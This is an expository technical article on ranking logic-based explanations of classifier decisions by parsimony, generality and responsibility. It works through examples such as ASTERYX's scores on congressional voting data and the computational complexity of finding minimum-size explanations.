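# Scoring symbolic explanations: parsimony, generality and how they conflict

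## Why one decision has many symbolic explanations

A symbolic explanation of a machine-learning model's decision is a list of conditions on the input. In one form, the conditions together guarantee the decision; in the other, changing them would reverse it. Researchers derive these lists using formal logic, so the guarantee covers every possible input, not only those that someone tested. This work is part of explainable AI, a field that tries to make a model's output understandable to the people who use the model or are affected by its results. A single decision can have thousands of correct explanations, too many for anyone to read, so they need to be ranked. The two most common criteria are parsimony, which favours shorter explanations, and generality, which favours explanations that hold for more cases, but the explanation that ranks highest on one sometimes differs from the one that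 ranks highest on the other.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, use the example of a model that decides whether Alice is eligible for a loan. The model is a *classifier*, a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of classes, here "eligible" or "not eligible". Its *features* are the properties it reads, such as annual income. An *instance* is one complete input, with a value for every feature, such as Alice's application. A *literal* is a condition on a single feature, such as "annual income = $20,000". The model turns Alice down. One explanation is that her annual income is $20,000, and another is that an income of $35,000 would have changed the outcome.

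LIME and SHAP, the best-known explanation tools, instead give each feature a number meant to measure how much it contributed to the decision. Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues (2021) observe in *ASTERYX* that a rejected applicant can't learn directly from such numbers which values were enough for the rejection or what to change. Popular informal methods of this kind also lack a logical guarantee. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) cites an explanation that was consistent with both a declined loan application and an approved one.

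### Sufficient reasons and counterfactual explanations

Suppose a classifier f gives the instance v the class f(v). A set S of literals, all true of v, is a *sufficient reason* for that decision if it meets two conditions:

1. Every instance x that satisfies all the literals in S has f(x) = f(v).
2. No proper subset of S meets the first condition.

If the values in S are held fixed, the class stays the same whatever values the other features take, and dropping any one literal from S breaks this guarantee. To check the second condition, it is enough to try removing the literals of S one at a time rather than test every smaller subset, because adding a literal can never break a guarantee.

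*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) gave this definition under the name "prime implicant explanation", which comes from Boolean logic. Other groups use "abductive explanation". *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) treats all three names as equivalent.

A *counterfactual explanation* is a set C of literals of v such that some instance x agrees with v on every feature outside C but f(x) ≠ f(v), and no proper subset of C allows this. Much of the literature calls such a set a contrastive explanation. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, reserve "counterfactual" for a stricter notion, because changing the values in a contrastive explanation can reverse the decision but is not guaranteed to. In one of Marques-Silva's examples, a small list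 of rules labels an animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and a length of 5 as a dolphin. Length alone is a contrastive explanation, since a length of 4 would reverse the label, but a length of 3 would not. With yes/no features, each value can change in only one way, so flipping every literal in the set and keeping the rest of the instance as it is will reverse the decision.

The function f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3), where each feature is 0 or 1, outputs 1 at the instance (1,1,1). The literal x1 = 1 guarantees this output whatever x2 and x3 are, and the literals x2 = 1 and x3 = 1 together guarantee it whatever x1 is. The decision therefore has two sufficient reasons, {x1} and {x2, x3}. The set {x1, x2} also guarantees the output, but it fails the second condition because x1 alone is enough.

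To reverse the decision, a change must make both sufficient reasons false. Setting x1 to 0 is not enough, because x2 and x3 still keep the output at 1. Setting either x1 and x2 or x1 and x3 to 0 works, so the two counterfactual explanations are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. In general, every counterfactual explanation is a minimal set that shares at least one literal with each sufficient reason, and the same holds with the two types swapped. The complete collection of one type is therefore enough to compute the other, and Ignatiev and colleagues credit this duality with making it possible to enumerate both efficiently.

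An explanation can be "minimal" in two senses. It is *subset-minimal* if removing any literal would stop it from explaining the decision. It is *minimum-size* if no other explanation of the decision has fewer literals, which is how *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) defines the most concise justification. Every minimum-size explanation is subset-minimal, as Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. The converse is false, since {x1} and {x2, x3} in the same example are both subset-minimal but only {x1} is minimum-size.

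The difference matters because the usual procedure guarantees only subset-minimality. It starts from the whole instance and tries to delete literals one by one, keeping each deletion if the remaining literals still guarantee the decision. On (1,1,1), if it tries x1 first, it deletes x1, must then keep x2 and x3, and returns {x2, x3}. If it tries x2 first, it returns {x1}. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) describes the same dependence on order in its own algorithm and accepts a subset-minimal answer. Finding a minimum-size answer requires searching among all the candidates, which is NP-hard even for a single decision tree.

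### How the number of explanations grows

Two explanations are easy to read side by side. Slightly larger models already make this awkward. Shih and colleagues built a toy classifier for university admissions with four yes/no features: work experience, first-time application, a pass in the entrance exam, and a sufficient grade average. It admits an applicant who has all four, and that decision has three sufficient reasons:

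- work experience and grades;
- work experience, first-time application and exam;
- first-time application, exam and grades.

An applicant who received only the middle sufficient reason might conclude that grades played no part in the decision, or, with only the last one, that work experience played no part. Neither conclusion follows, because a sufficient reason leaves out features it does not need, even though another sufficient reason may need them.

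Even sixteen features can produce a long list of explanations. The same paper includes a classifier that predicts a US House member's party from sixteen recorded votes. Its classification of one Republican has 30 sufficient reasons, and the two smallest contain nine votes each.

A majority vote illustrates why the number of explanations grows so quickly. Suppose a model has 15 yes/no features and outputs 1 when at least 8 of them equal 1, and consider the instance in which all 15 do. Any 8 features guarantee the output, since the other 7 cannot outvote them, but no 7 features do. The sufficient reasons are therefore the C(15,8) = 6,435 sets of 8 features. All have the same size, so each is both subset-minimal and minimum-size. A majority vote over 13 features has 1,716 sufficient reasons and one over 21 has 352,716, with every two extra features multiplying the count by a little under four.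 There are just as many minimal counterfactual explanations, because changing any 8 features reverses the output and changing fewer does not.

One decision can have many explanations even when the model is a decision tree, and decision trees have a reputation as the most readable classifiers. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) proved that the number of sufficient reasons for one instance, even counting only those of minimum size, can be exponential in the size of the tree and the instance. They then trained trees on 90 standard datasets and counted the sufficient reasons. One image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664, some of them with very different pixels. The table gives medians per instance for five of the datasets.

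| Dataset | Sufficient reasons | Minimum-size sufficient reasons | Counterfactual explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| compas (reoffending) | 16 | 2 | 13 |
| recidivism | 10,387 | 2 | 54 |
| spambase (junk e-mail) | 15,712 | 4 | 50 |
| mnist38 (handwritten 3s and 8s) | 14,849,376 | 32 | 62 |
| lending loan | 459,258,918,095,775 | 3 | 157 |

These counts probably overstate how many different reasons there are to choose from. The trees turn a number such as income into several yes/no tests, and the counting treats those tests as independent, even though an income above $40,000 is always also above $30,000. Accounting for these links would shorten or merge some of the reasons, but even a large correction would leave the loan applicant with far more reasons than anyone could read.

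On the loan data, requiring minimum size cuts hundreds of trillions of candidates to a median of three. The requirement is less effective for some instances in the digit data, where Audemard and colleagues stopped after listing 10,000 minimum-size reasons. Counterfactual explanations are comparatively few for trees, but this does not carry over to other models. Boumazouza and colleagues studied neural networks that recognise single digits, replacing each network with a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) trained to imitate it near the image in question. For the network that recognises the digit 6, they found an average of 79,520 counterfactual explanations per image, and 640,868 for one image.

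### Why correctness cannot choose

Each sufficient reason in these counts guarantees the decision without exception and contains no superfluous literal, so two of them can differ and both be correct. Different explanation methods can also give different answers for the same prediction, a worry known as the "disagreement problem". Marques-Silva points out that, from a formal standpoint, these answers may simply be different valid explanations.

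Even the single path that a decision tree follows for an instance does not settle which explanation to choose. The path can contain literals that the prediction does not need. In a tic-tac-toe tree that Marques-Silva analyses, the path tests five features, although two of them suffice for the prediction. The path also depends on how the tree was built. For the function x1 OR (x2 AND x3) and the instance (1,1,1), a tree that tests x1 first follows the path {x1}, while a tree that tests x2 and then x3 reaches the same output by the path {x2, x3}. Both trees compute the same function, and the definition of a sufficient reason depends only on the function.

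Leaving the choice to chance, or to the order in which an algorithm deletes literals, disadvantages the person who receives the explanation. In the majority vote, two correct explanations can have only one feature in common, and any given feature is missing from 3,003 of the 6,435 sufficient reasons. If that feature were the applicant's age, a lender could give a correct explanation that never mentions age. A criterion fixed in advance at least removes the lender's freedom to choose among explanations, provided it does not end in a tie.

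Another option is to summarise all the explanations instead of choosing one. Audemard and colleagues compute, for each literal, the share of all sufficient reasons that contain it. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) use the same measure in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*. They call an explanation of minimal size the "obvious answer" to the question of which one to present, and offer the summary as an alternative that takes every explanation into account. However, the scores don't show which literals are sufficient together. In the three-feature example, each literal appears in one of the two sufficient reasons, so all three score one half, and a reader could not tell from the scores that x1 = 1 is sufficient alone while x2 = 1 also needs x3 = 1. Like LIME and SHAP, this method gives one number per feature, though its numbers are better founded.

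Anyone who wants to present an actual explanation therefore needs a standard beyond correctness, and three recur in the literature:

- *Parsimony* ranks explanations by how few literals they have.
- *Generality* ranks them by how many instances they explain.
- *Precision* is the share of the instances satisfying an explanation's literals that receive the same prediction as the original instance.

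Every sufficient reason has a precision of 1, so precision cannot be used to choose among them. It becomes useful when explanations are allowed to have exceptions. Bassan and colleagues report that critics think an absolute guarantee over all possible inputs can make explanations too long to be informative, and that many researchers now require only that the prediction hold with at least some chosen probability.

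## Scores for length, coverage and responsibility

ASTERYX, a system by Boumazouza and colleagues, lists a decision's explanations and scores them for parsimony and generality. It also scores a third property, *responsibility*, which depends on how many explanations the decision has. Each property gets its own score, and the user chooses which to rank by, because the researchers hold that relevance depends on the application and the reader.

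### How ASTERYX finds the explanations

ASTERYX can explain any classifier with yes/no features, because it uses only the classifier's outputs. To explain an instance x, it first collects instances that differ from x in at most r features. These form the *neighbourhood* of x, written V(x,r), with *radius* r. They come from the dataset if one is available, and otherwise from altering x. ASTERYX then trains a random forest to reproduce the classifier's labels for these instances.

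The forest then stands in for the classifier. Its translation into logic is small enough for a computer to search, but *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a guarantee derived from a stand-in does not necessarily hold for the original model. ASTERYX can translate a few kinds of model directly into logic without the forest, including neural networks with binary weights and activations.

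ASTERYX translates each tree into logical clauses, one to rule out each path that ends in output 0. A further constraint expresses the majority vote among the trees. Together, the clauses and this constraint form a formula that is true of an instance exactly when the forest outputs 1.

If the forest outputs 0 for x, the formula contradicts the feature values of x. A SAT solver, which decides whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula true, can then search for the source of the contradiction. ASTERYX keeps the formula fixed and allows the solver to drop any of the feature values. A minimal group of feature values that contradicts the formula is a sufficient reason, since the forest cannot output 1 while those values hold. A minimal group whose removal ends the contradiction is a counterfactual explanation. Efficient tools already existed for both of these well-known search problems,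 so ASTERYX needs no solver of its own. If the forest outputs 1, the same procedure works on the negated formula.

### The three scores

For each property, Boumazouza and colleagues state an ordering condition that any score for it must satisfy and give one example formula. Below, e is an explanation of the instance x, f is the classifier, and E(x,f) is the set of all explanations of x of the same type as e (sufficient reasons or counterfactuals).

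The parsimony condition is that e1 scores higher than e2 exactly when e1 has fewer literals. The example formula is

parsimony(e) = 1 / size(e).

Any other decreasing function of size would produce the same ranking as 1/size. The choice of function matters only if someone combines scores, for instance by averaging them, which the paper allows. With 1/size, going from two literals to three lowers the score by 1/6, while going from 20 to 21 lowers it by only 1/420.

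Generality depends on the *extent* of an explanation. This is the set of instances in the neighbourhood that get the same prediction as x and have e among their own explanations. The condition is that e1 scores higher than e2 exactly when its extent is larger, and the formula is the extent's share of the neighbourhood:

generality(e) = |Extent(e,x,r)| / |V(x,r)|.

The user has to choose the radius. With n yes/no features, a radius of 1 covers x and its n nearest neighbours, and a radius of n covers every possible input.

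Responsibility is meant to capture how far one explanation accounts for the decision. A sole explanation is fully responsible, and each additional one dilutes the responsibility of the rest:

responsibility(e) = 1 / |E(x,f)|.

The ordering condition for responsibility compares one explanation across two instances and gives it a higher score in the instance with fewer other explanations. Within a single decision, every explanation gets the same score. In the majority vote over 15 features, for example, all 6,435 sufficient reasons score 1/6,435. The paper acknowledges that this formula cannot rank a decision's explanations and adds a version that takes the highest responsibility of e over all instances in the neighbourhood V(x,r) that have e among their explanations.

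The word "responsibility" has an older meaning in work on causation. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) adapts Chockler and Halpern's definition to classifiers. Under this definition, the responsibility of a single feature value is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other values that have to change before changing this one reverses the outcome. A value scores 1 if changing it alone reverses the outcome, and 1/2 if one other value has to change too. A value therefore scores higher when it belongs to a shorter counterfactual, however many other counterfactuals exist, whereas the ASTERYX score ignores length and counts the alternatives.

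### Scoring the congressional votes

Boumazouza and colleagues illustrate the method with the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Congressional Voting Records*, which cover 435 members of the US House of Representatives and 16 key votes from 1984. They trained a neural network to predict a member's party, with 1 for Republican and 0 for Democrat. To explain its output of 0 for one member, they trained a forest of three trees on that member's neighbourhood, where the forest reached an accuracy of 91.66%. The trees use eight of the sixteen votes:

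- Tree 1 outputs 1 if X5 = 1 and either X4 = 1 or X15 = 0.
- Tree 2 outputs 1 if X4 = 1 and either X11 = 0 or X16 = 1.
- Tree 3 has two ways to output 1: X9 = 1, X12 = 1 and X11 = 0, or else X9 = 0, X14 = 1 and X5 = 1.

The explanations involve four of these votes: a freeze on physicians' fees (X4), aid to El Salvador (X5), the MX missile (X9) and education spending (X12). The member's values are X4 = 0, X5 = 0, X9 = 1 and X12 = 0 for these votes, and X11 = 0, X14 = 1, X15 = 0 and X16 = 1 for the other votes in the trees. All three trees output 0.

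The forest outputs 1 only if at least two trees do, so a sufficient reason must prevent two trees from outputting 1 together. The literal X5 = 0 keeps tree 1 at 0 and X4 = 0 keeps tree 2 at 0, so {X4, X5} is a sufficient reason. The set {X5, X12} is another because it keeps tree 1 at 0 and blocks both of tree 3's paths to 1, one of which needs X12 = 1 and the other X5 = 1. The third sufficient reason, {X4, X9, X12}, keeps trees 2 and 3 at 0. The four counterfactual explanations are the minimal sets that share a literal with each of these three.

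Boumazouza and colleagues list the seven explanations without scoring them. The scores below come from applying their formulas to the three trees at radius 1, where the neighbourhood consists of the member and the 16 instances that differ from it in one vote.

| Explanation | Parsimony | Generality | Responsibility | Neighbourhood responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason {X4, X5} | 1/2 | 15/17 | 1/3 | 1 |
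| Sufficient reason {X5, X12} | 1/2 | 15/17 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Sufficient reason {X4, X9, X12} | 1/3 | 14/17 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Counterfactual {X4, X5} | 1/2 | 13/17 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Counterfactual {X4, X12} | 1/2 | 12/17 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Counterfactual {X5, X12} | 1/2 | 11/17 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Counterfactual {X5, X9} | 1/2 | 11/17 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

All 17 instances get the output 0, because no single change brings more than one tree to 1. A sufficient reason with k literals explains 17 − k of them, because it stops applying only when the changed vote appears in one of its literals. The two shorter reasons are therefore also more general.

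Widening the radius keeps this order but changes the gaps. At radius 16 the neighbourhood contains all 65,536 possible inputs, and the scores drop to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The three-literal reason is now half as general as the others, whereas at radius 1 it scored only slightly lower. A reader who sees only the radius-1 score of 14/17 might think the explanation covers most cases, when it covers an eighth of all inputs.

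### Why equally short counterfactuals differ in generality

All four counterfactuals have two literals, so parsimony can't separate them, but generality can because a neighbour has to pass more tests before it shares a counterfactual. The counterfactual's literals must be true of the neighbour, flipping both must reverse the neighbour's prediction, and flipping only one must not. For each counterfactual, the next table lists the single votes whose change makes a neighbour fail one of these tests.

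| Counterfactual | A literal becomes false | The change no longer reverses the prediction | Part of the change is enough | Instances left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {X4, X5} | X4, X5 | none | X9, X12 | 13 |
| {X4, X12} | X4, X12 | X9, X11 | X5 | 12 |
| {X5, X12} | X5, X12 | X11, X15 | X4, X9 | 11 |
| {X5, X9} | X5, X9 | X14, X15 | X4, X12 | 11 |

For the original member, setting both votes in {X4, X12} to 1 makes trees 2 and 3 output 1 and reverses the prediction. For a neighbour with X9 = 0, tree 3 no longer depends on X12, so the same change affects only tree 2's output and the prediction stays at 0. For a neighbour with X5 = 1, tree 1 already outputs 1, so setting X4 to 1 is enough without changing X12.

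It is debatable whether that last kind of neighbour should count against an explanation, because someone in the neighbour's position who followed the advice would still get the other outcome, only with an unnecessary change. The definition of extent excludes such neighbours because e must be one of the neighbour's own explanations, which have to be minimal. If they were included, {X4, X5} would hold for 15 instances and the other three counterfactuals for 13 each, so {X4, X5} would still rank first, but {X4, X12} would lose its one-instance lead over the other two. That lead comes from the minimality requirement and is little evidence of how widely the advice works.

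A concept from Ignatiev and colleagues helps to explain the lead of {X4, X5}. They pair a counterfactual change with a *support*, a set of features that, if kept at their current values, guarantee that the change works whatever values the remaining features take. Setting X4 and X5 to 1 needs a support of only one feature, X11, because trees 1 and 2 both output 1 as long as X11 stays at 0. Setting X4 and X12 to 1 needs two, X9 and X11. Changing X5 and X9 also needs two, X14 and X15, and setting X5 and X12 to 1 needs three, for example X9, X11 and X15. At radius 1, a change with a one-feature support can fail for at most one neighbour. The {X4, X5} change fails for none, because X16 = 1 is also a sufficient support and one flip cannot undo both.

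Two sets of literals, {X4, X5} and {X5, X12}, appear in both halves of the score table. Both score 15/17 as sufficient reasons, but as counterfactuals they score 13/17 and 11/17 respectively. A generality score therefore means little unless the reader knows which type of explanation it belongs to, and a sufficient reason's score is not comparable with a counterfactual's because they measure different things.

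### A tie-breaker that leaves the ties

The neighbourhood version of responsibility gives all three sufficient reasons here the maximum score of 1, although it was meant to separate explanations of the same decision. For the neighbour with X12 = 1, tree 3 outputs 1, so the prediction stays at 0 only because trees 1 and 2 both output 0. {X4, X5} is therefore that neighbour's only sufficient reason and has a responsibility of 1. Likewise, {X5, X12} is the only sufficient reason for the neighbour with X4 = 1, and {X4, X9, X12} is the only one for the neighbour with X5 = 1. A larger radius cannot separate the three reasons, because the score is a maximum over instances and adding instances never lowers it.

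The counterfactuals tie for a different reason. Every neighbour that shares one of them has exactly four counterfactuals, like the original member, so the highest possible responsibility is 1/4. Some of the four differ between neighbours, but the score depends only on their number.

Taking a maximum also lets a single instance determine the score. An explanation that is the only one for one neighbour, but one of thousands for every other neighbour, gets the same score as an explanation that is the only one for every neighbour. An average would distinguish the two. Boumazouza and colleagues present the formula as one example and allow variants, but they do not discuss averaging.

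For some decisions, no such refinement can distinguish between the explanations. In the majority vote over 15 features, every sufficient reason has a parsimony of 1/8 and, at radius 1, a generality of 1/2 and a neighbourhood responsibility of 1/3,003. The features play interchangeable roles, so any score based only on the model's behaviour gives all 6,435 explanations the same value. The lender could therefore still choose an explanation that leaves out the applicant's age.

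### How many explanations there are to score

The experiments in ASTERYX used larger models, including the digit-recognising networks already mentioned. These networks have binary weights, and each recognises one of five digits in MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Boumazouza and colleagues reduced the 784 pixels in each image to black or white. They picked about 1,500 images and used forests of ten trees, with radius 250 and about 200 neighbours per image. They also explained neural networks trained on three smaller datasets: SPECT (heart scans), MONKS (artificial classification problems) and breast cancer. For these, every instance in the dataset counted as a neighbour.

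| Classifier | Accuracy of the forest | Average number of counterfactuals | Highest number | Average time to list them (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 98% | 35,790 | 285,219 | 21.49 |
| Digit 2 | 93% | 63,916 | 546,005 | 42.11 |
| Digit 5 | 99% | 99,174 | 633,416 | 77.72 |
| Digit 6 | 96% | 79,520 | 640,868 | 50.86 |
| Digit 8 | 95% | 4,846 | 65,554 | 2.35 |
| SPECT | 99% | 204 | 700 | 0.12 |
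| MONKS | 98% | 15 | 41 | 0.03 |
| Breast cancer | 82% | 947 | 5,541 | 1.5 |

The solver had 600 seconds per instance. The longest runs for digits 2 and 5 used all of it, so the true counts for those two are probably somewhat higher. Translating a forest into logic took about a second for the digits and at most 3.42 seconds in any experiment. Computation is therefore manageable for models of this size.

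ASTERYX reports counts only for counterfactuals, stating that the number of sufficient reasons is of the same order of magnitude. Later results suggest that this is not always true. Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Explanations for Multi-Label Classification*, extended the method to classifiers that can give an instance several labels at once, and counted both types of explanation. They found an average of 2,025 counterfactuals and 23,167 sufficient reasons, more than eleven times as many, for a dataset of restaurant reviews. The averages were 4,971 and 11,956 for a version of MNIST with extra labels such as "odd" and "prime".

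The restaurant reviews also show that parsimony scores are comparable only between explanations of the same outcome. One review got the label "food" but not "service" or "ambience". A sufficient reason for the "food" label alone has five literals, including the presence of the word "delicious". A sufficient reason for all three outcomes has twelve, most of them about words absent from the review. The score falls from 1/5 to 1/12 because the second explanation covers three outcomes instead of one.

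For the digits, the scores would leave many ties. Explanations of a 784-pixel image can have at most 784 different lengths, and digit 5 has 99,174 counterfactuals on average, or at least 126 per possible length. If generality is computed from the sample of 200 neighbours, it can take only about 200 values, which leaves nearly 500 counterfactuals per value. Ranking by either score could eliminate most of the list and still leave too many explanations tied at the top for anyone to read.

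The scores also differ in how much computation they need. Parsimony requires only counting literals. Generality for a sufficient reason requires checking which neighbours satisfy its literals. For a counterfactual, it also requires testing the change and its smaller parts on each neighbour. Neighbourhood responsibility requires the complete list of explanations for every neighbour that shares the explanation. For digit 5, each list takes 78 seconds on average, so covering 200 neighbours would take more than four hours for one image.

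### What the experiments leave untested

The experiments in ASTERYX do not apply the explanation scores. They test whether the translation into logic stays small and whether the solver can list the counterfactuals in reasonable time. They also include pixel heatmaps, which use separate scores for single features. In about 100 samples, the pixels ranked most important matched those of SHAP in 20% to 46% of cases. Boumazouza and colleagues describe their heatmaps as simpler and easier to understand but report no test with readers. The heatmaps also do not show a user which of 99,174 counterfactuals to read.

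The team's later work did not fill this gap. *A Model-Agnostic SAT-based approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2022) leaves the assessment of explanations to future research, which would aim to get closer to how people use them. The 2023 paper on classifiers with several labels reports counts and running times. Boumazouza's doctoral thesis, *Modèles prédictifs & raisonnement avec les explications* (2022), includes work on measures of explanation quality, but the evaluation described in its abstract concerns scores for single features.

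ASTERYX also leaves open how the properties relate to each other, saying only that the links between them deserve study. This matters for its proposal to let the user choose, because the choice has consequences only where the scores disagree. Parsimony and generality rank the member's three sufficient reasons in the same order. But parsimony gives no order for the four counterfactuals, so a user who picked it would not learn that one of them holds for more neighbours than the rest.

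## The case for the shortest explanation

Although parsimony leaves many ties, most researchers who compute sufficient reasons aim for short ones. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, observe that the field typically assumes the smallest sufficient set gives the better interpretation. One argument is that every literal takes some of the reader's attention. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* describes smaller explanations as easier for people to inspect, communicate and act on. A second argument is that superfluous literals mislead readers about what mattered. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give the example of unnecessary literals distracting a physician from the symptoms crucial for a diagnosis. Length is also easy to measure, because counting literals requires no dataset or choice of radius, and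 two people who count the same list get the same number.

These arguments don't all support the same standard. The argument about superfluous literals requires only subset-minimality, which every sufficient reason already has. For the function x1 OR (x2 AND x3), the attention argument favors {x1} over {x2, x3}, but the argument about superfluous literals doesn't. Coste-Marquis and Marquis, in *From Explanations to Intelligible Explanations*, also mention the argument that an explanation is at least as probable as any other explanation it follows from logically. This too applies only when one explanation contains the other, since {x1} follows from {x1, x2} but not from {x2, x3}.

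### Redundant literals in decision trees

Superfluous literals are common in practice, even in the paths of decision trees. Izza and colleagues call a path redundant if it contains such literals. They trained trees on public datasets with two tools, Interpretable AI and ITI, and found that on average 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% in the ITI trees were redundant. In the worst cases, redundant paths covered 89% and 98% of all possible inputs.

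Small trees also have redundant paths. In published examples of "optimal sparse" trees, which researchers design to be small and readable, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. Izza and colleagues also checked 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers, and every one had at least one redundant path.

They also proved that some redundancy is unavoidable. For example, a decision tree for a function that outputs 1 if at least one of m features is 1 has to test the features one at a time until it finds a 1. Its longest path to the output 1 therefore has m − 1 literals with the value 0 followed by one with the value 1, although the last literal alone is sufficient. Changing the order of the tests only changes which feature comes last.

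In deep trees, a path can be much longer than the sufficient reasons it contains. In one ITI tree for thyroid data, a path of 40 tests contained sufficient reasons of five or six literals. Part of that difference probably comes from repeated tests of the same feature, which ITI allows. Removing redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds per Interpretable AI tree, compared with 70 seconds to train one. These results are a strong case against showing people the raw path, but they do not help to choose between two sufficient reasons of different lengths.

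### Dropping one literal at a time

The deletion procedure can start from a path as well as from a whole instance. To test a literal, a program uses a solver to search for a *counterexample*, an input that satisfies all the other remaining literals but gets a different prediction. The literal stays only if the solver finds one.

The table shows the procedure on the tic-tac-toe tree that Marques-Silva analyses. The instance is (0,0,1,0,1) and the prediction is 1.

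| Literal tried | Counterexample | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| X1 = 0 | none | drop |
| X2 = 0 | none | drop |
| X3 = 1 | (0,0,0,0,1) | keep |
| X4 = 0 | none | drop |
| X5 = 1 | (0,0,1,0,0) | keep |

The result is {X3 = 1, X5 = 1}. With n features, the procedure needs n checks, and how long each check takes depends on the model. For a decision tree, the program looks for a path that is compatible with the remaining literals but leads to a different prediction, which takes polynomial time. For a neural network, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the check as NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. To make the check faster, the paper merges neurons that behave alike into a smaller network. Its output range always encloses the original output, so a guarantee for the smaller network also holds for the original.

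Work on neural networks, such as *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026), still removes one feature at a time. Dropping several together is risky because each may be unnecessary only while the others stay fixed. At (1,1,1), for example, the output of x1 OR (x2 AND x3) stays 1 if x1 or x2 changes alone, but not if both do. In *FAME*, Boumazouza and colleagues calculate a bound on the worst effect that a group of features can have together. If the bound shows that the group cannot change the predicted class, they drop it in one step.

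Their method also does not need an order in which to delete features. Choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. They report smaller explanations and shorter running times than VeriX+, the leading earlier method. The guarantee covers only a chosen range of changes around the original input, so these explanations can be shorter than ones that must hold for every possible input.

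### Searching for a minimum-size explanation

Marques-Silva also describes a search that guarantees a minimum-size answer, which deletion cannot do. The program keeps a list of sets, each of which must share a literal with every sufficient reason. The list starts empty, and the program repeats three steps:

1. Find a smallest set of literals M that shares at least one literal with every set on the list.
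2. Ask the solver for a counterexample to M. If there is none, stop and return M.
3. Otherwise, add to the list the set of literals that are false in the counterexample.

Step 3 is valid because a sufficient reason must rule out the counterexample, so it must contain a literal that is false there. When the search stops, no sufficient reason is smaller than M, because every sufficient reason also shares a literal with each set on the list.

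For x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at (1,1,1), M is empty at first. The counterexample (0,0,0) puts the set {x1, x2, x3} on the list. If the program then tries {x2}, the counterexample (0,1,0) adds the set {x1, x3}. If it tries {x3} next, the counterexample (0,0,1) adds {x1, x2}. Now x1 is the only literal in all three sets, and {x1} has no counterexample, so the search ends.

Each round requires finding a smallest set that shares an element with each of the others, which is NP-hard, and there can be many more rounds than features. For a decision tree, a program can list all the counterfactual explanations in polynomial time, because each path with a different prediction yields at most one, but finding the smallest set that shares a literal with each of them is still NP-hard.

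| Model | One subset-minimal explanation | One minimum-size explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Neural network | n checks, each NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues proved that finding the shortest explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for neural networks with the common ReLU activation. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. They also proved that, with n features, it is just as hard to guarantee an explanation within a factor of slightly less than √n of the minimum length. These results concern the worst case, so a method without guarantees may still find short explanations quickly.

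### How short the shortest explanations are

Linear models are simple enough for researchers to compute minimum-size explanations routinely. In *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, Fernandes and Rocha do this for linear models with a *reject option*, which lets the model abstain when it is unsure. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It predicts positive if the score is above an upper threshold, predicts negative if the score is below a lower threshold, and rejects the instance if the score falls in between. A human expert may then take over, and may want to know why the model abstained.

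For a positive prediction, their method starts from the lowest score the model could give if every feature were free to vary. It calculates how much fixing each feature at its actual value raises that score, then fixes features, largest gain first, until the lowest score reaches the threshold. Suppose the score is 5x1 + 3x2 + 2x3, the threshold is 5 and the instance is (1,1,1). The gains are 5, 3 and 2, so fixing x1 is enough. No shorter explanation can exist, because no set of k features has a larger total gain than the top k. Sorting the n features takes most of the time, so the running time grows in proportion to n log n.

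A rejected instance is harder to explain, because the score must stay between two thresholds. One feature may matter more for keeping the score below the upper threshold and another for keeping it above the lower one, so a single ranking of features no longer works. Fernandes and Rocha give each feature a variable that is 1 if the explanation includes it and 0 if not. An integer programming solver then minimises the sum of these variables while keeping the score between the thresholds. Integer programming problems are NP-hard in general.

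They tested the method on logistic regression models for ten datasets with 4 to 784 features and compared it with AbLinRO, an earlier method that guarantees only subset-minimality. The table gives the average number of features per explanation for five of the datasets.

| Dataset (features) | Accepted, minimum-size | Accepted, AbLinRO | Rejected, minimum-size | Rejected, AbLinRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
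| Breast cancer (30) | 1.69 | 1.69 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Covertype (54) | 20.06 | 22.64 | 43.57 | 44.51 |
| Spambase (57) | 28.20 | 30.19 | 44.03 | 48.89 |
| Sonar (60) | 42.33 | 52.44 | 39.33 | 48.80 |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 (784) | 253.2 | 361.3 | 533.0 | 573.3 |

The new method was also much faster. Explaining an accepted digit took 23 milliseconds and a rejected one 167 milliseconds, while AbLinRO needed more than a minute for either. AbLinRO solves a separate optimisation problem for each feature, and the new method solves at most one per instance. The NP-hard formulation was not an obstacle in these tests.

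The savings in length vary widely, from 30% for accepted digits to none for breast cancer. Some averages rest on few cases. The model rejected only three of the 41 digits in the experiment, for example. One result also looks wrong. On a heart disease dataset, the minimum-size explanations of rejected instances average 6.84 features, more than AbLinRO's 6.61, which should be impossible. The paper does not comment on this.

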